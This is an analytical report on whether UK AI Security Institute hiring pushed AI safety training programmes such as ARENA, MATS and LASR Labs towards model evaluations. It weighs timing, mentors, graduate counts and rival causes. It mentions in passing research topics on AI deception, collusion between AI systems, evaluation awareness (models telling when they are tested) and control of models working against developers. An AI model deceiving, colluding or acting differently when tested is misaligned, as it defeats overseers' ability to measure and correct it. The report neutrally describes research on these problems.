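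ARENA has kept its evaluations week. On the following course, participants' confidence in specific evaluation design tasks rose from 4.2 to 9.0 out of 10, according to the *ARENA 5.0 Impact Report*. ARENA taught evaluations again in September 2025 (*ARENA 6.0 Impact Report*) and in June 2026 (*ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*). By then it had expanded its curriculum considerably but still gave evaluations only one week.

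### Fifteen months from the first appeal to the first class

Hogarth first asked AI researchers to get in touch on 18 June 2023. ARENA's first evaluations week began 15 months later, on 16 September 2024. In between, ARENA ran a course without an evaluations week, although the UK institute was already advertising for researchers. If ARENA added the week in response to the institute's recruitment, the early appeals were not enough to prompt it.

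The lag looks much shorter if the signal was the release of Inspect in May 2024. ARENA opened applications on 6 July and closed them two weeks later, set a coding test at the end of the month, and interviewed candidates from 4 to 7 August. The course started on 2 September and reached evaluations two weeks later. The first class to use the software therefore came about four months after its release, which is fast for a new week of teaching and may help to explain the bugs.

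It is unclear when ARENA decided to add the week. A new team took over between the two courses, with Chloe Li as programme lead and James Hindmarch as her collaborator on the curriculum. New staff often change a course, and they may have planned to teach evaluations before Inspect existed, then adopted Inspect as the most convenient tool.

The new week came too late to affect the UK institute's early growth, because the first people to take it did not finish the course until October 2024.

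### Mentors from the UK institute at MATS

MATS was supporting evaluation research before the UK institute's staff became mentors there. In its winter 2023–24 programme, 63 participants worked with mentors for ten weeks in Berkeley. Evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous abilities made up 18% of their research, compared with 44% for interpretability and 17% for oversight and control (ways to supervise models and to limit the damage from one that works against its developers). MATS also ran a workshop on language-model evaluations that winter.

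Drew, Vaughan and colleagues wrote in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024) that interpretability had been over-represented and that MATS intended to increase the share of evaluations, oversight and control. The plan for summer 2024, which MATS gave in the comments on the retrospective, reduced interpretability to 35% and raised oversight and control to 27%, but it also reduced evaluations and demonstrations by one percentage point, to 17%.

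The number of MATS scholars working on evaluations probably still rose, because the programme grew to about 90 people that summer. If the plan held, about 15 of them worked on evaluations or demonstrations, up from about 11 in the winter, and about 24 worked on oversight and control, also up from about 11.

The arrival of mentors from the UK institute is better evidence of change. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, the call for that winter's programme, names no mentor from a government institute. By September 2024, *Apply to MATS 7.0*, the call for the programme that began in January 2025, listed the UK institute among the mentors' employers.

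Two of these mentors were Oliver Sourbut and Sid Black, who tested whether models could act autonomously. According to MATS's *AI Evaluations*, they wanted scholars to build evaluations "directly applicable to common threat models for AI", or to work on the threat models themselves. They preferred experienced software engineers for building evaluations and were especially keen on work with heavy infrastructure, such as Docker, which runs programs in isolation from the rest of a computer. They encouraged people with unusual knowledge, for example of the dark web, for threat modelling. MATS had averaged about three scholars per mentor the previous winter, so the two probably supervised no more than six people.

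Sourbut was a MATS scholar in 2021–22, before the UK institute existed. The institute's link with MATS may therefore have come as much from former participants as from any decision by MATS to serve a new employer.

Some of the change was relabelling, and counting all eight mentors whom MATS lists under "AI Evaluations" as evaluation mentors would overstate how far the programme had moved. At least four of them (Evan Hubinger, Owain Evans, Stephen Casper and Francis Rhys Ward) had mentored for MATS before. Hubinger, of Anthropic, offered projects ranging from experiments to alignment theory. Steven Basart, of the Center for AI Safety, offered work on defending models against attack, as well as a test of practical virology skills.

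MATS has continued to work with the UK institute. Cozmin Ududec, who leads the institute's work on the science of evaluation, has offered projects on predicting when a model will cross a capability threshold (MATS's *Stream overview*). In summer 2026, when MATS had grown to 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the research groups that fellows could join included the institute, Anthropic's alignment team and Redwood Research (MATS's *Summer 2026*).

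MATS came closer than the other programmes to mentioning government hiring. In the comments below the retrospective, its representative called the creation of the institutes "wonderful", mentioned being in touch with two former scholars at the UK institute, and wanted to help the US institute with hiring. These comments are good evidence that MATS saw the institutes as employers for its scholars by spring 2024, but weaker evidence that vacancies determined which research it supported, since its plan in the same discussion did not increase the share for evaluations.

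### What employers told MATS

MATS also asked employers what they needed. In the winter and spring of 2024 it held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, reports the results.

"Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams" sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Connectors develop new theories and research directions. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

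The AI companies' safety teams and the organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators most. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for Amplifiers, because at that size somebody has to manage people. Hardly anyone was looking for Connectors, although many MATS applicants hoped to become one. MATS decided to favour Iterators when selecting scholars, while trying not to exclude Amplifiers.

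Evaluators do not appear as a separate need in these findings. This is only weak evidence against the idea that every employer was short of them in early 2024, because yams and colleagues classified people by how they work, not by subject. Interpretability researchers are not a separate category either, and a good Iterator could easily become a good evaluator. The analysis also leaves out governance organisations, because MATS had too little data on them, and it does not identify the interviewees, so readers cannot tell whether the UK institute's needs influenced the results.

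The interviews matter more for whom MATS admitted than for what it taught. yams and colleagues thought it more reliable to choose applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch in ten weeks. If they were right, an employer's influence on MATS would show up mainly in its choice of mentors and scholars. The interviews led to only one change in selection, a shift towards people who run experiments quickly. The UK institute presumably welcomed this, as did nearly every other employer.

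### LASR Labs

LASR Labs, formerly AI Safety Hub Labs, puts people in teams of four to write a research paper in 12 weeks. In *Apply to LASR Labs*, from spring 2024, it listed earlier projects on the science of deep learning, collusion between AI systems, alignment theory for reinforcement learning, deception in language models, interpretability probes and concept extrapolation (how a model applies a concept to unfamiliar cases). It said it was also "excited about" other areas, including capability evaluations and AI control, but did not explain why.

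LASR Labs had used supervisors from the UK institute by April 2025, according to *LASR Labs Summer 2025 applications are open*. The latest call, *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*, also names a supervisor from the institute, Satvik Golechha of the Model Transparency Team. The call's topics include evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can make test results unreliable.

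LASR Labs has also changed how it describes its past work. In *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open*, it wrote that its projects had historically focused on "AI control, evaluation, and alignment". Its 2024 list of earlier subjects included neither control nor evaluation. The newer description may be accurate for the rounds since then, but it relabels the earlier ones.

### Writing tests for Inspect at Arcadia Impact

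Inspect Evals is the public collection of ready-made tests that the UK institute announced in November 2024. It began as a joint project of the institute, Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact's AI Safety Engineering Taskforce, which Justin Olive and Alexandra Abbas started (Manifund's *Inspect Evals*). The taskforce managed the collection and trained volunteers by having them add to it.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a five-week training schedule in which a technical project manager leads a group of five to ten volunteer engineers. After an introductory week, each volunteer plans how to turn a published test into an Inspect program, how to score answers and how to check that the program works. The manager and another volunteer review the plan. The volunteer then writes the code, gets more comments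 from both reviewers, and submits the finished test with a report on its results.

The checks are close to professional practice. Volunteers work in pairs to verify each other's tests, and the project follows the standard that Black and colleagues wrote for the UK institute. A new version of a test should reproduce the published result to within 5%. This is hard because the original researchers often don't report settings that affect the score, and because volunteers who can't afford to run the whole test may run a random part of it, at a cost of up to $100. If a model's true score is 60% and the volunteer runs 100 questions, the result will be more than five percentage points out by chance about a quarter of the time, so volunteers have to learn to distinguish a faulty test from chance error.

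This was both new content and a new project for the employer. A volunteer's work went into a collection that the institute had helped to found. JJ Allaire, the institute engineer who had announced the collection, mentored its maintainers. Abbas and colleagues wrote that the groups were meant to keep up with the rapid publication of new tests and to improve the skills of open-source software contributors. They did not mention preparing people for government jobs.

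The UK institute paid for developing and maintaining the collection, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded the volunteer groups. The institute's influence here came through a contract and a shared project, so the groups might well have existed even if it had not been hiring.

Arcadia's work and the changes at LASR Labs are connected. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, by Draganov and Robertson, describes LASR Labs and the engineering taskforce as two ways Arcadia was already collaborating with the UK institute. Counting them as two programmes that each decided to move towards the institute would therefore exaggerate how widespread the change was. Arcadia later set up an eight-person alignment research team that works closely with the institute's own.

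### The Astra Fellowship's relaunch

The relaunched Astra Fellowship also covers evaluations, but there is little sign of a change. The Constellation Institute first advertised the fellowship in autumn 2023 to increase the number of people working on AI safety. Four of its mentors also mentored for MATS that winter, according to *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship*. Constellation recruited again in August and September 2025 for a longer programme that began in January 2026.

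Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists model evaluations as one of four main topics for technical research fellows, alongside alignment, control and oversight. But at least one member of the first group had worked with METR, which specialises in evaluations, so the topic was probably not new. The listed mentors come from AI companies, non-profits and a foundation, and none is from the UK or US institute. Constellation says it wants to place people in the "highest-impact roles" but does not single out government.

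### The four programmes compared

| Programme | Before | What it added, and when | People | Reason given | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning | A week on evaluations, including Inspect, September 2024 | 33 on the first course | Evaluations had become crucial, and good teaching materials were lacking | New content |
| MATS | 18% of research on evaluations and demonstrations, no mentors from the institutes | Mentors from the UK institute, for January 2025 at the latest | Probably up to six with the first two mentors | None specific to these mentors; evaluations could support policy and further research | New mentors, some relabelling |
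| LASR Labs | Six subjects, none of them called evaluation | Interest in capability evaluations, spring 2024; supervisors from the UK institute by April 2025 | Teams of four | None | New mentors, some relabelling |
| Arcadia Impact's engineering taskforce | New programme | Five-week groups writing tests for Inspect Evals, by July 2025 | 5–10 per group | Keeping up with new tests and improving volunteers' skills | New projects for the employer, new content |

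All the new mentors and projects in the table came from the UK institute, and none from its much smaller US counterpart.

### Measuring models or making them safe

One objection to these changes is that measuring a model does not make it safe. An evaluation can show that a model would help somebody build a weapon, but someone else has to fix the problem, and nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. If newcomers learn to write tests because that is where the jobs are, fewer of them will work on the harder problem of making models safe. The field is small enough for one programme to affect the balance between the two kinds of work. Drew and colleagues estimated that it had about 500 technical researchers, so a MATS programme with 60 scholars was equivalent to 12% of that number.

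MATS was aware of this risk in general terms. Drew and colleagues wrote that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the field. They therefore aimed for a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some of the work would be useful even if other approaches failed. The figures for 2024 are consistent with that aim. Interpretability remained the largest subject, and the biggest increase was in oversight and control, which is work intended to make AI safer to use.

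ARENA does not seem to have replaced existing material with evaluations. They take up one of its three compulsory taught weeks, but ARENA lengthened the course by a week when it added them. Participants still learn interpretability and the reinforcement learning methods that companies use to make models behave as intended.

Even the UK institute's mentors did not treat evaluations as sufficient. In his description for scholars, Sourbut invited ideas about "what's next after evals?" and suggested interpretability, control and alignment as possible answers. But an evaluation can lead directly to a safer model, for example when a tester finds a way round the model's safeguards and the company fixes them.

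In 2024, a commenter on MATS's retrospective who worked in AI policy complained that the programme was adapting too slowly to the growth of government work and risked becoming "an upskilling program for the scaling labs" (the big AI companies). The commenter cited a survey asking 23 scholars which employers they wanted at a careers fair, in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top. The commenter thought most scholars could do more good at the UK or US institute, at METR or in a new organisation, and pointed to the ERA fellowship, which was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and related technical work.

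MATS replied that the main obstacle was finding mentors. It had approached 25 researchers in AI governance, policy and national security before its next two programmes, and seven more had expressed interest. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had supervised ten of the scholars, defended the scholars' preferences. He considered the institutes and METR solid options for people who wanted to do evaluations, but said that most scholars worked on other subjects and that those studying interpretability had good reason to prefer a company with a strong interpretability team. He saw good arguments for evaluators working both inside and outside companies.

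The survey was small, and scholars can ask for an employer at a careers fair without wanting to work there. Still, the institutes would probably have ranked higher if government jobs had been drawing MATS scholars away from other safety research in early 2024.

The objection applies more strongly to Arcadia's volunteer groups, whose members spent all five weeks on evaluations and mostly rebuilt tests that other people had designed. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged a related danger, that a central collection could create "evaluation monocultures", in which everybody runs the same tests and misses the same problems. But five weeks is a small part of a career, and an engineer who has learned to check a test carefully can use that skill in other safety research.

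This route into the field has since narrowed. According to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*, the London non-profit now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Others can still report faulty tests but can no longer submit new ones.

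## How many programme graduates the institutes took

Graduates of at least three training programmes have taken jobs at the UK institute, but there is no published count. The fourth premise, that graduates got jobs at the institutes, is therefore true for the UK, though the numbers are probably small. By a rough estimate, 5 to 27 graduates of the main technical programmes joined each year, out of about 175. There is no figure for the US institute, which had few vacancies and could offer most of them only to US citizens.

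### What the programmes report

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. The 72 people who replied were 46% of the total, which implies about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS did not count jobs at the institutes separately. Nearly all of these alumni had applied to MATS before the UK institute began hiring, so they can't have applied in the hope of a job there.

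The closest thing to a count comes from MATS staff, who in spring 2024 mentioned two former scholars working at the UK institute. They were roughly 1% of MATS's alumni at the time (about 220), although there may have been others. In a later comment, collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd wrote that "several" alumni worked at the institute.

MATS's more recent figures don't show how many alumni worked at the UK institute, because they combine it with other employers. In its autumn 2025 call for applications, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them were at organisations that included the UK institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and RAND.

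GovAI, a London research organisation that trains people for AI policy work, also names the institute without giving a number. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the institute as a destination for people who had completed its three-month fellowships and for former visiting researchers who had spent a year at GovAI. Some of them may have taken policy jobs rather than technical ones.

| Programme | People covered | Reported outcome | At the UK institute |
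|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 72 respondents from about 157 alumni, 2021–23 | 49% working or interning on alignment or control | Not counted separately |
| MATS | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% in AI safety or security | Part of a group of over 200 |
| ARENA, autumn 2024 | 33 participants | 4 had full-time AI safety jobs | Employers not given |
| ARENA, autumn 2025 | 27 participants | 4 had full-time AI safety jobs | Employers not given |
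| LASR Labs | Earlier groups, number not given | 90% went on to AI safety or security | Some |
| GovAI | Fellowship alumni, a year later | About 60% in longer-term AI governance roles | Some |

The ARENA figures are low partly because ARENA asked people on the last day of the course, before most had time to find a job. Even these figures may include someone who returned to an existing post, since the four with jobs in 2025 were starting or continuing full-time safety work, according to the *ARENA 6.0 Impact Report*. The MATS figures are probably too high, because people with good news are more likely to answer a survey. MATS (2026) warned that the 123 respondents to a 2025 alumni survey were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

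Adding the programmes' figures together would count some people twice. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had also done another fellowship. Seven people had links to both MATS and ARENA. If one of those seven joined the UK institute, both programmes could correctly count the same hire. The true overlap is probably larger, because Clay relied on LinkedIn, where people often leave out their less prestigious fellowships.

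Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as safety work. If it is roughly right, government bodies and companies together employed less than half of the alumni who stayed in the field.

### Openings compared with graduates

The UK institute's technical team grew from about 30 people in May 2024 to 100 in March 2026, an average increase of 38 a year. The institute also had to replace people who left. Its turnover is unknown, so this estimate assumes annual rates of 15% and 25%. For an average team of about 65, those rates mean about 10 and 16 replacements a year, for a total of about 48 and 54 openings a year, respectively.

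MATS trained roughly 150 people in its winter 2023–24 and summer 2024 programmes. ARENA's autumn courses have had about 30 participants each, so two courses would add about 60, for a total of roughly 210 places. If a fifth of the people had attended both programmes, these places would represent about 175 individuals. The estimate excludes LASR Labs and several smaller programmes. It also excludes GovAI's fellows (81 in 2025, or 74 according to its director's introduction) because few of them were preparing for technical jobs.

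Nobody has published the share of the institute's openings that went to programme graduates, so it is not known how many of the 175 got jobs there. The table shows three possibilities.

| Openings filled by graduates | Hires a year at 15% turnover | Hires a year at 25% turnover | Share of 175 graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 3% |
| 25% | 12 | 14 | 7–8% |
| 50% | 24 | 27 | 14–16% |

The estimate depends little on the turnover rate but varies fivefold with the share of openings that went to graduates. Kidd's "several" is a weak check on that share. His comment is undated, but he treated the summer 2024 programme as recent, so he probably wrote it in late 2024 or early 2025, when the institute may have had about 50 technical staff. If "several" meant five to ten people, MATS alumni would have made up 10–20% of the team. Adding graduates of other programmes would bring the share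 close to the middle row.

Even on the most generous assumptions about institute hiring, about five in six graduates went elsewhere. They also competed with graduates from earlier years. MATS alone had trained 446 people by the start of 2026.

The estimate also depends heavily on growth. If the team stays at 100, turnover of 15–25% would create only 15 to 25 openings a year, and graduates would fill about a quarter of those, or four to six. The team may already have stopped growing, because the institute still described its technical staff as "100+" in November 2026. Meanwhile, MATS has grown, with about 120 offers for its summer 2026 programme alone.

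If graduates also filled 25% of openings at the US institute, they would take one to three jobs a year, based on the earlier rough estimate of five to ten openings. The actual number is probably lower because of the citizenship rule.

### Senior jobs and junior graduates

Many of the UK institute's openings did not suit a typical programme graduate. The 2024 research scientist post, for example, involved leading projects. Kidd said the median age of MATS fellows was 27 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. About 20% had no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% had a doctorate. According to the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, 55% of ARENA participants in autumn 2024 had a bachelor's as their highest degree.

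Employers across the field have described the same mismatch. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, some of them from government bodies. It found that the main constraint on technical organisations was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Without more supervisors, a team can't properly support more juniors even if its budget grows, so employers in this position prefer recruits who can already work alone. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but could not get permission for more posts. MATS did not identify them, so it is unclear whether the UK institute was one.

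Kidd told the podcast that hiring managers had money and a clear need for staff but could not find good enough applicants. He thought this was why many people did some retraining and then failed to get hired. He heads a programme that aims to bring people up to employers' standards, so he has an interest in this explanation, but it fits what MATS heard in the interviews. The companies' safety teams wanted experience too. In early 2024, yams and colleagues found that these teams most wanted experienced researchers with a strong machine-learning background.

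In the 2024 survey, which covered the whole field, one MATS alumnus said they had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints and had begun to doubt that they would have much impact. Another said the skills and workshop paper from MATS had led directly to a job in alignment. Overall, 39% of respondents thought job recommendations would help them. None of these comments is specifically about the institutes.

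The mismatch is only partial, because some "graduates" are experienced professionals, such as the ten long-serving software engineers on ARENA's autumn 2024 course. The UK institute, AISI, has also recruited at lower levels, and said in its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Model Transparency* advert that it was open to "a range of experience levels". When Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving, he used *Reflections on AISI* to urge experienced research directors to take over his job. He also told people earlier in their careers that few places were better for combining public service with advanced safety research under good mentors, but he did not say how many early-career jobs there were.

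Having a mentor at the institute may help a candidate more than taking a course. In the 2025 interviews, employers said the most convincing evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. A MATS fellow supervised by one of the institute's researchers would have this kind of evidence, but someone who had only completed ARENA's exercises would not. Employers also complained that three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently.

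It is unclear how far the institute could use this kind of evidence. In a name-blind sift, a mentor would not know that an application came from a former fellow. Appointments by exception gave managers more freedom to seek out people they already knew, but managers still had to interview them. In any case, the institute's first mentors at MATS supervised too few people for this route to have led to many placements in the first year.

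### Other ways in

The institute also recruited directly from AI companies. Irving and Pawan Mudigonda both came from Google DeepMind. In the Model Transparency advert, AISI said its technical staff included people from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and leading universities. The AI Security Institute describes its 100-plus technical staff similarly, adding non-profit labs to the list. It does not mention training programmes, but some of the staff may still have been fellows, since employers usually describe recruits by their last job.

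Universities supplied people at different career stages, from professors such as Summerfield to recent graduates such as Davies. A doctoral student can build the research record that the institute wants without a fellowship. Kidd advises many people who hope to work in AI safety to stay in academia and finish their degrees.

Government experience was more useful for leadership and policy jobs. Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors, had been the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute says some of its policy, operations and strategy staff came from Downing Street and the national security community. People could also work with the institute on secondment or through a contractor, without joining its staff. GovAI seconds some researchers to government departments, including the science department that housed the institute until 2026, but it has not said whether any of them worked at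 the institute.

These routes overlap, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. A survey taken when Oliver Sourbut finished MATS, for example, would have missed his later job at the UK institute, which had not yet been founded. If a fellow works at a company for two years before joining the institute, the programme may record only the company job, and the institute may record only the company as the previous employer.

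### Wanting a job and getting one

How many graduates the institutes hired is a separate question from how many people the prospect of working there attracted to the programmes, though the two are often confused. In the comment that mentioned "several" alumni at the UK institute, Kidd also wrote that 87% of MATS alumni were interested in working at an AI safety institute. About 310 people had completed MATS by the end of summer 2024. If the 87% applied to all of them, about 270 were interested, while the UK institute had hired only several.

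Kidd's figure suggests that the institutes had a large pool of willing candidates, but not that people applied to MATS because they hoped to work at one. People can express interest in government work without committing to it, and may still prefer Anthropic, which was one of the top three choices in MATS's careers fair survey. Kidd was also describing alumni, whose interests may have changed during the programme.

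Application numbers are also inconclusive. Applications for GovAI's three-month fellowships rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025. But GovAI also opened a fellowship in Washington and increased its places from about 36 to 81, so applicants per place fell from about 270 to 220. Applications to ARENA fell from about 350 for the autumn 2024 course to about 280 a year later, although the UK institute was growing quickly and two of its staff gave careers talks on the later course.

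## Whether government hiring caused the change in training

The UK institute's hiring was probably one of several causes of the shift towards evaluations, and training programmes would probably have taken up the subject without it. Between September and December 2023, while the institute was still a small team, two leading AI companies promised to test their models regularly, a non-profit offered a bounty for test tasks, and a foundation offered millions of dollars for new benchmarks. Any of these could have persuaded a course organiser that newcomers should learn to build evaluations.

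### Company safety frameworks

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), promising to strengthen its safety measures as its models became more capable. It would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It would also test every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Anthropic would pause training if a model came close to a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready.

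Anthropic's policy included a sample test of whether a model could act on its own. It had five tasks, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks counted as a warning sign. This rule is cautious because a model that succeeds on only 10% of tries has a 65% chance of passing a task. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and welcomed outside work on evaluations. A teacher could have learned more about the job from the policy than from the UK institute's early appeals for researchers.

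OpenAI announced a Preparedness team that October to evaluate its models for catastrophic risks. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported two vacancies, for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer. A colleague advertised the team on the Effective Altruism Forum in *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, so the news reached many of the same people as Hogarth's appeal. OpenAI also ran a competition to identify overlooked dangers, offering up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits, and looked for recruits among the best entrants. The competition received hundreds of entries, according to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*. The UK institute launched its own bounty a year later.

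In December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to rating each model on four risks (cyber-attacks, weapons such as biological ones, persuasion and autonomy) and releasing only those rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place. According to a forum summary, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, OpenAI would test its models at least every time effective compute doubled. If effective compute rose 16-fold, OpenAI would need at least four rounds of testing and Anthropic two, plus Anthropic's quarterly checks. Such promises create continuing work because tests that are too easy for a new model have to be replaced.

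The evidence on jobs is much weaker, because it includes only two vacancies and neither company has published how many evaluators it hired to keep its promises. Governments also had some influence on the frameworks. Anthropic wrote that its policy was partly in the spirit of emerging proposals from the UK, EU and US, and OpenAI linked its new team to its contributions to the UK's Bletchley summit. But that influence came from government policy and would have existed even if governments had hired nobody.

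### Independent evaluators

Apollo Research started in May 2023, a month before Hogarth's first appeal. By its first anniversary, it had grown from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months (Apollo Research, 2024). Its *18-month update* (2024) reported five more hires by December 2024. METR was also recruiting. It offered a bounty for difficult agent tasks in December 2023 and advertised for machine-learning engineers on 16 May 2024, according to its posts.

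These were small employers. In May 2024 the UK institute's technical team was at least twice the size of Apollo's entire staff. However, Apollo also influenced teaching more directly than a job advert does. It wrote a beginner's guide to evaluations, gave lectures and workshops, and mentored MATS scholars, and it said it did this to grow the field.

In its first year, the independent evaluator Apollo lost some candidates to industry because it could not make offers quickly enough or match their salary expectations. METR, another independent evaluator, is now much better able to compete for staff. A Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), put METR's top advertised salary at $503,000, more than two and a half times the UK institute's usual ceiling. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said the shortage was of people, not money. This is good evidence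 of demand in 2026, but it cannot explain why a course changed in 2024.

Government also contributed to some of the independent evaluators' growth. The UK institute contracted Apollo to build tests for deception, and METR lists the institute among its funders. Someone who trained for a job at Apollo may therefore have been responding indirectly to government spending, even if they never considered a government job.

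### Philanthropic money

In November 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for proposals for benchmarks measuring how well AI agents perform consequential real-world tasks. It expected to give $300,000 to $3 million per project. By the time it closed the call in July 2024, it had funded $25 million in grants, two and a half times the US institute's annual budget. It said it made the call because models like GPT-4 had progressed surprisingly fast and existing tests had failed to settle disagreements between experts. Its examples of suitable projects included tasks from METR and from Anthropic's policy.

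Open Philanthropy also funded training. Li and colleagues thanked it for its "generous support" in the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*, and MATS thanked it in its report on employers' needs. It funded Arcadia's volunteer groups as well. It supported at least three of the four programmes that moved towards evaluations, at a time when it wanted more evaluations built. None of the three has said that the foundation asked for the change.

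Funders could also influence individual researchers. According to yams and colleagues, funders of independent research told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's calls. A researcher who needed a grant in early 2024 therefore had a reason to learn about evaluations even if they didn't want a job at an institute.

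By 2025 the foundation and the institutes were closely connected. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* reported that the institutes had used two benchmarks funded through the 2023 call, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking, to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The new call encouraged applicants to use Inspect and included several research questions from a UK institute list. Philanthropic money was therefore a fairly independent influence in 2023, but much less so by 2025.

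### More capable models

Testing becomes more valuable when models start to succeed at dangerous tasks some of the time, because a model that fails every one does not need very precise measurement. In September 2023 Anthropic thought that Claude 2 and similar models did not yet present significant risks of catastrophe, but saw a real risk that the next generation would.

Models then improved quickly, from less than 2% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, when it first came out, to 25% for OpenAI's o3 by early 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

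Governments, companies and funders were all reacting to better models, so the other explanations also depend on them. Better models can explain why so many organisations took up evaluations within about a year, but not why ARENA taught the UK institute's software or why MATS chose mentors from the institute.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, but they lead to somewhat different expectations about when and where courses should have changed.

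| Main cause | When courses change | Reasons organisers give | Where the change is largest | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government hiring | After June 2023, especially after detailed adverts or Inspect | Jobs at the institutes | London | US-facing programmes turn away |
| Company frameworks | After September 2023 | Company jobs or policies | California | Little change |
| Independent evaluators | Gradually from 2023 | METR, Apollo or their research | London and Berkeley | Little change |
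| Philanthropic money | After November 2023 | Grants | Wherever funded programmes are | Growth, if funding grows |
| More capable models | Gradually after GPT-4, in March 2023 | The importance of testing | Everywhere | Continued growth |

### Timing

The new teaching at ARENA and Arcadia, and LASR Labs' stated interest in evaluations, all came after the UK government began recruiting, so hiring could have caused them. But they also came after the company frameworks and Open Philanthropy's call. ARENA's first evaluations week began 15 months after Hogarth's appeal, 12 months after Anthropic's policy, about 10 months after Open Philanthropy's call and 9 months after OpenAI's framework. These possible causes all fell within a six-month period, so the order of events cannot show which of them led to the change in training.

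The release of Inspect in May 2024 is closer in time to the change. ARENA's *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, which invited applications that July, announced the added week. ARENA therefore decided to add it either before Inspect's release or within about two months afterwards, so the decision may or may not have been a quick response to the software.

Research at MATS is stronger evidence against government hiring as the cause of the change. In winter 2023–24, before the institutes offered many jobs, nearly a fifth of that research was already on evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

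### Stated reasons

ARENA's organisers said they added the new week because evaluations are important and good teaching materials were lacking. In their report, which has a section on careers, they recorded that 24 of the 33 participants were applying for AI safety jobs or planning to, but they did not say that any participant wanted to work for a government.

When yams and colleagues described what employers needed, their example companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The best direct evidence that a programme had government employers in mind is still the spring 2024 comments in which MATS staff welcomed the institutes.

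These statements are fairly weak evidence that training changed because of the general importance of evaluations rather than because of vacancies. Organisers may think it sounds better to say that a subject matters than that it leads to jobs, and people often consider a subject important partly because respected employers are recruiting for it. If the UK institute's growth helped convince ARENA that evaluations had become crucial, ARENA's stated reason would not show that influence.

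### London and California

London programmes did change more. ARENA and Arcadia added new teaching, while in Berkeley MATS mainly added mentors and Astra hardly changed.

Training programmes in London changed more than those in Berkeley, which counts against company frameworks as the main cause. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so if their needs had driven the change, programmes in nearby Berkeley should have changed at least as much as those in London. The difference also counts against the independent evaluators as the main cause, since METR is in Berkeley.

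Apollo complicates the comparison because it was in London, in the same building as ARENA. When ARENA advertised the location to applicants, it listed Apollo and BlueDot Impact among the organisations there, but not the UK institute. LASR Labs also used the building. People running a London course could have become interested in evaluations through informal conversations with Apollo staff.

MATS also had less room to change because it already supported a good deal of evaluation research, and the comparison covers very few organisations, some of them connected. The difference between the cities is therefore only weak evidence of an influence specific to London. That influence could have come from the UK institute, which is larger, or from Apollo, which is closer.

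### After February 2025

None of the programmes examined here turned away from evaluations when the prospect of US government jobs collapsed in early 2025, as some should have if that prospect had drawn them there. MATS kept working with evaluators, and the relaunched Astra included evaluations. One of MATS's recommendations from its late-2025 interviews with employers and funders was to place people directly in policy work, which suggests that it had not given up on government. Training as a whole kept growing, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships in 2026.

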